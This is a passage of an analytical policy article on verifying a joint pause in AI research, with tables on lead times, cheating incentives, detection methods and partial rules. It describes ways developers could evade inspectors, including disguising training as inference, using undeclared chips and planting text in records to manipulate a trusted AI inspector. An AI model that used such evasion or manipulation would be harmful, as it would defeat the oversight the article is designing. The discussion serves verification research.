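| A lead of 3 calendar months, before the pause | 3 old-pace months | 15 old-pace months |
| The same lead after the pause | 1.8 old-pace months | 9 old-pace months |
| A lead of 3 old-pace months, after the pause | 1.8 old-pace months | Follower 3 ahead |

If the leader is three calendar months ahead, the follower closes 40% of the gap at either research speed, because faster research also made the original gap larger. The danger is greater when the two developers are close together. If research runs five times as fast, a lead equal to three months of progress at the old pace shrinks to about 18 days, and the follower ends the pause ahead.

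If both developers would normally run at the same constant speed, the follower overtakes only when

share of normal speed kept > calendar lead ÷ length of pause

For a 12-month pause, the limit is 25% with a three-month lead, about 67% with the eight-month lead over China that IFP estimates, and only 4% between two companies half a month apart. Close American rivals would therefore have to check each other more strictly than the United States and China would, although the American companies share courts that could enforce the agreement.

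These figures leave out compounding. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the multiplier, so that the follower's secret progress also speeds up its secret research. The follower then gains 7.4 months of progress at the old pace instead of 6, and resumes at a multiplier of 7.7. If it had kept a quarter of its normal speed, it would gain 35 months instead of 15. Compounding therefore adds far more to a large breach than to a small one. Under Forethought's median values, it would add almost nothing to the small breach, because software progress speeds up by only 3.5% with each doubling.

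A developer could make slow, secret progress during a pause with few chips. In Forethought's equations, parallel research has diminishing returns, so a developer that cuts its research computing by 90% still makes software progress at a quarter of the normal speed, and one that keeps only about 2% still progresses at a tenth of it. A hidden site with 2% of the computing power could test ideas and train small models, but it would need more than 11 years to finish a training run that takes three months on the full supply. The developer would have to wait until the pause ended to build its improvements into a large model, and rivals might then notice that its first new model was suspiciously good.

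Automation also gives inspectors less time to find a breach. At a multiplier of 5, a developer secretly breaking the pause would make as much progress in about two and a half months as it would have made in a year at the old pace.

When AI speeds up research, the parties to a joint pause also need a better chance of detecting cheating. Suppose discovery wipes out a cheating developer's secret progress and sets it back by another 12 months of work at the old pace. If research still moves at the old pace, a 9% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating lose on average. If research moves five times faster, the chance has to be 33%. A developer that expects its rivals to cheat may decide to cheat first. For this reason, Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

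### What the companies have offered

Proposals for joint pauses predate the present acceleration. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme that relied on tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if such tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this is easy to agree to when no pause is imminent.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. Its conditions were that well-resourced developers in several countries would stop on the same terms, and that the agreement would specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour, not committing to a pause. It has not had to give anything up so far, because nobody has built the verification system that such a pause depends on.

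*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' open letter of 28 July, asks the American government to support tools for pacing automated research and calls for an international effort to produce them. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they did not want a pause. The letter also does not specify a trigger, length or penalty.

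That helped it to attract signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to a tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories on the evening of publication included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" played down the danger of extinction. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it allowed people who disagreed about the risks to sign.

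Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, took a stronger position in September. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns, and he also wanted the companies' own frameworks to become widely mandated safety requirements for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

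The same essay shows why voluntary slowdowns may not spread on their own. Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, at least in the short term, but he says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows down alone risks losing.

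Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it, six days after Pachocki's essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and then seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Musk's support partly made up for SpaceX's absence from the July letter. But Amodei rejects a full pause, so the leaders agree on slowing down without specifying by how much.

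### Who gains if the ranking stays the same

A joint pause protects the leader by keeping the followers behind, so the followers have a reason to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. China would give up less in a temporary pause, since it could resume the race from the same distance behind. China may also come to want a pause for its own safety. IFP expects dangerous capabilities to spread as training gets more efficient, and Chinese developers eventually to face the same risks as American ones.

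American opponents have the opposite worry, that a slowdown would let China take the lead. This is a strong objection to a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one to a joint pause that inspectors can verify. The AI Futures Project points out that even if only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to distil and steal from them.

Critics at home say that a slowdown would protect established companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's call came from the company winning the race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic.

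The claim that a joint pause protects established companies is partly right. If every developer stops, whoever is ahead stays ahead and can keep selling the best product. If the pause applies only to frontier models, smaller companies can keep working up to that level, and the leaders' advantage shrinks. A pause protects established companies most when it also stops everyone below the frontier, or when only large companies can afford to prove compliance.

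A great deal of money is also at stake, with about 40% of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit motives and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Public opinion is less of an obstacle. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

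Companies may also need government help to make an agreement lawful. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, warned that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. A government could instead set the same rules for all the companies.

### What inspectors would have to check

To verify a full research pause, inspectors would have to look for large training runs, smaller experiments, and research done by the developer's best existing model. That research can continue even if the developer trains nothing.

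| Activity | Ways to detect it | Ways to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Power meters at data centres; satellite and infrared images that reveal undeclared sites | Disguise the pattern of power use, or tamper with the meter |
| Research experiments | Reports from secure hardware in the chips; repeating a sample of the declared work | Use undeclared chips |
| Research by the best model | A trusted AI that inspects the records; auditors with staff-level access | Disguise research as permitted work, or trick the AI inspector |

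Large training runs are the easiest to detect. IFP explains that in pretraining, thousands of chips work in sync, which causes large, coordinated peaks in power use. Inference, or running a finished model, tends to draw less power and draw it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that the two may be trivial to tell apart if nobody tries to hide anything, but it is an open question whether this would still work against a developer that deliberately made training look like inference.

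To check smaller experiments, inspectors could repeat a random sample of a data centre's jobs and see whether the results match what the operator declared. Like a tax audit, this can deter cheating without checking everything. If 10% of the jobs break the agreement and repeating a job always exposes the breach, about 30 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 2% break it, which may be enough to keep research going at a tenth of its normal speed, inspectors need about 150 checks. These checks can't detect work on chips that the inspectors don't know about. Intelligence agencies would have to look for those chips through satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales.

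Research by the best model is harder to spot, and automation makes that research more important. A model that reads results and writes code for research is doing inference, just as it would be for a paying customer, so inspectors would learn little about the research from a power meter that separates training from inference. They would need to know what the model was working on. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would read a developer's confidential records, report only whether it had found a breach, and then have its memory wiped. But the developer might plant text in the records to manipulate the system, and IFP expects a constant contest between inspectors and developers who cheat.

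Some limits may be impossible to check even in principle. IFP gives the example of a rule that allows reinforcement learning only if its purpose is to make a model better aligned. To check compliance, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the training.

Anthropic considers a joint pause harder to verify than arms control, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but says that verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

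### What IFP recommends

IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. It thinks the United States might already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action. A reliable international agreement made today would probably need much more intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. With better verification tools, countries could restrict only the most dangerous research and let other uses of AI continue.

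IFP therefore wants the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to lead a verification consortium with the industry. The consortium would pay for research and give teams access to advanced chips, which they need for testing but often can't afford, since a single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million. It would also build a data centre designed for verification from the start, and intelligence agencies would try to evade its checks.

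IFP proposes a contest to test incentives as well as equipment. Each team would run a small cluster of AI chips under a mock agreement, such as a ban on pretraining. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. IFP acknowledges that the contestants would be weaker opponents than a real intelligence service.

It also recommends that American intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation, in case a deal becomes urgent before the technology is ready. It suggests two modest topics for the government's AI dialogue with China: shared guidelines for managing automated research, and which verification methods each side might accept. IFP does not think automation has gone far enough yet to justify carrying out a plan to slow research.

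### Rules that stop only part of the work

Rules that restrict only some research change both how much a developer gains by cheating and how easily it can hide the cheating. The AI Futures Project proposed several such rules for American companies in August 2026 and thought most could also work internationally.

A joint pause could set minimum shares of computing power for two uses. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Suppose a company had been using half of its computing power for software research, and its software was improving five times as fast as before automation. Cutting that share to 5% would be a tenfold reduction, but in Forethought's equations the software would still improve about 1.3 times as fast as before automation.

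A little hidden computing power helps the company less under the cap than under a full halt, because the cap already allows it some research. Over a year, hiding 5% of its computing power under a full halt would gain it about 15 months of software progress at the old pace, while hiding another 5% under the cap would gain it about 8. But the legal research makes cheating harder to detect, since auditors who find an experiment have to work out whether it fits within the permitted 5%.

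A company might also count capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would require it to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety. If the company used this share to improve its models, it would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

Another rule would let companies train new models but bar them from using their best ones for AI research. The group's best guess is that a model should have to be about nine months old before companies can use it for this research. Suppose a company's newest model multiplies the pace of research by 5 and its nine-month-old model multiplies it by 3. Under the rule, the company would make 36 months' worth of progress at the old pace in a year, instead of 60.

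| Rule | Progress allowed in a year | Example of a breach | Extra progress from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | None | Hides 5% of its computing power for research | 15 old-pace months |
| 5% cap on other computing | 15 old-pace months | Hides another 5% | 8 |
| Only models nine months old | 36 old-pace months | Uses its best model for a tenth of its research | 2.4 |

The last breach gains the least in this example, but it may be the easiest to commit because the company already has the model and the chips and doesn't need a secret site. If it used its best model for all its research, it would gain 24 old-pace months. The temptation also grows when new models improve quickly. If the newest model had a multiplier of 20 and the old one had 8, using the newest for a tenth of the research would gain 14 old-pace months in a year.

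This rule works differently if it binds only the leader. With a three-month lead at a multiplier of 5, the leader is 15 old-pace months ahead. If it must slow to 3 while its follower continues at 5, the follower catches up in seven and a half months. The follower would need only three months if the leader stopped altogether, but even with a slowdown, the leader has a growing reason to break the rule as its rival approaches. If the rule binds both, each slows down at the same stage of development and the leader stays three months ahead.

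The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, for instance to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. A company could then speed up by making its models safer, and might accept a training method that was ten times less efficient if it lowered the assessed risk enough. It would have less reason to hide chips but more reason to hide bad test results or look for lenient assessors. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments run it well, but more vulnerable than the simpler rules to incompetent or bad-faith governments.
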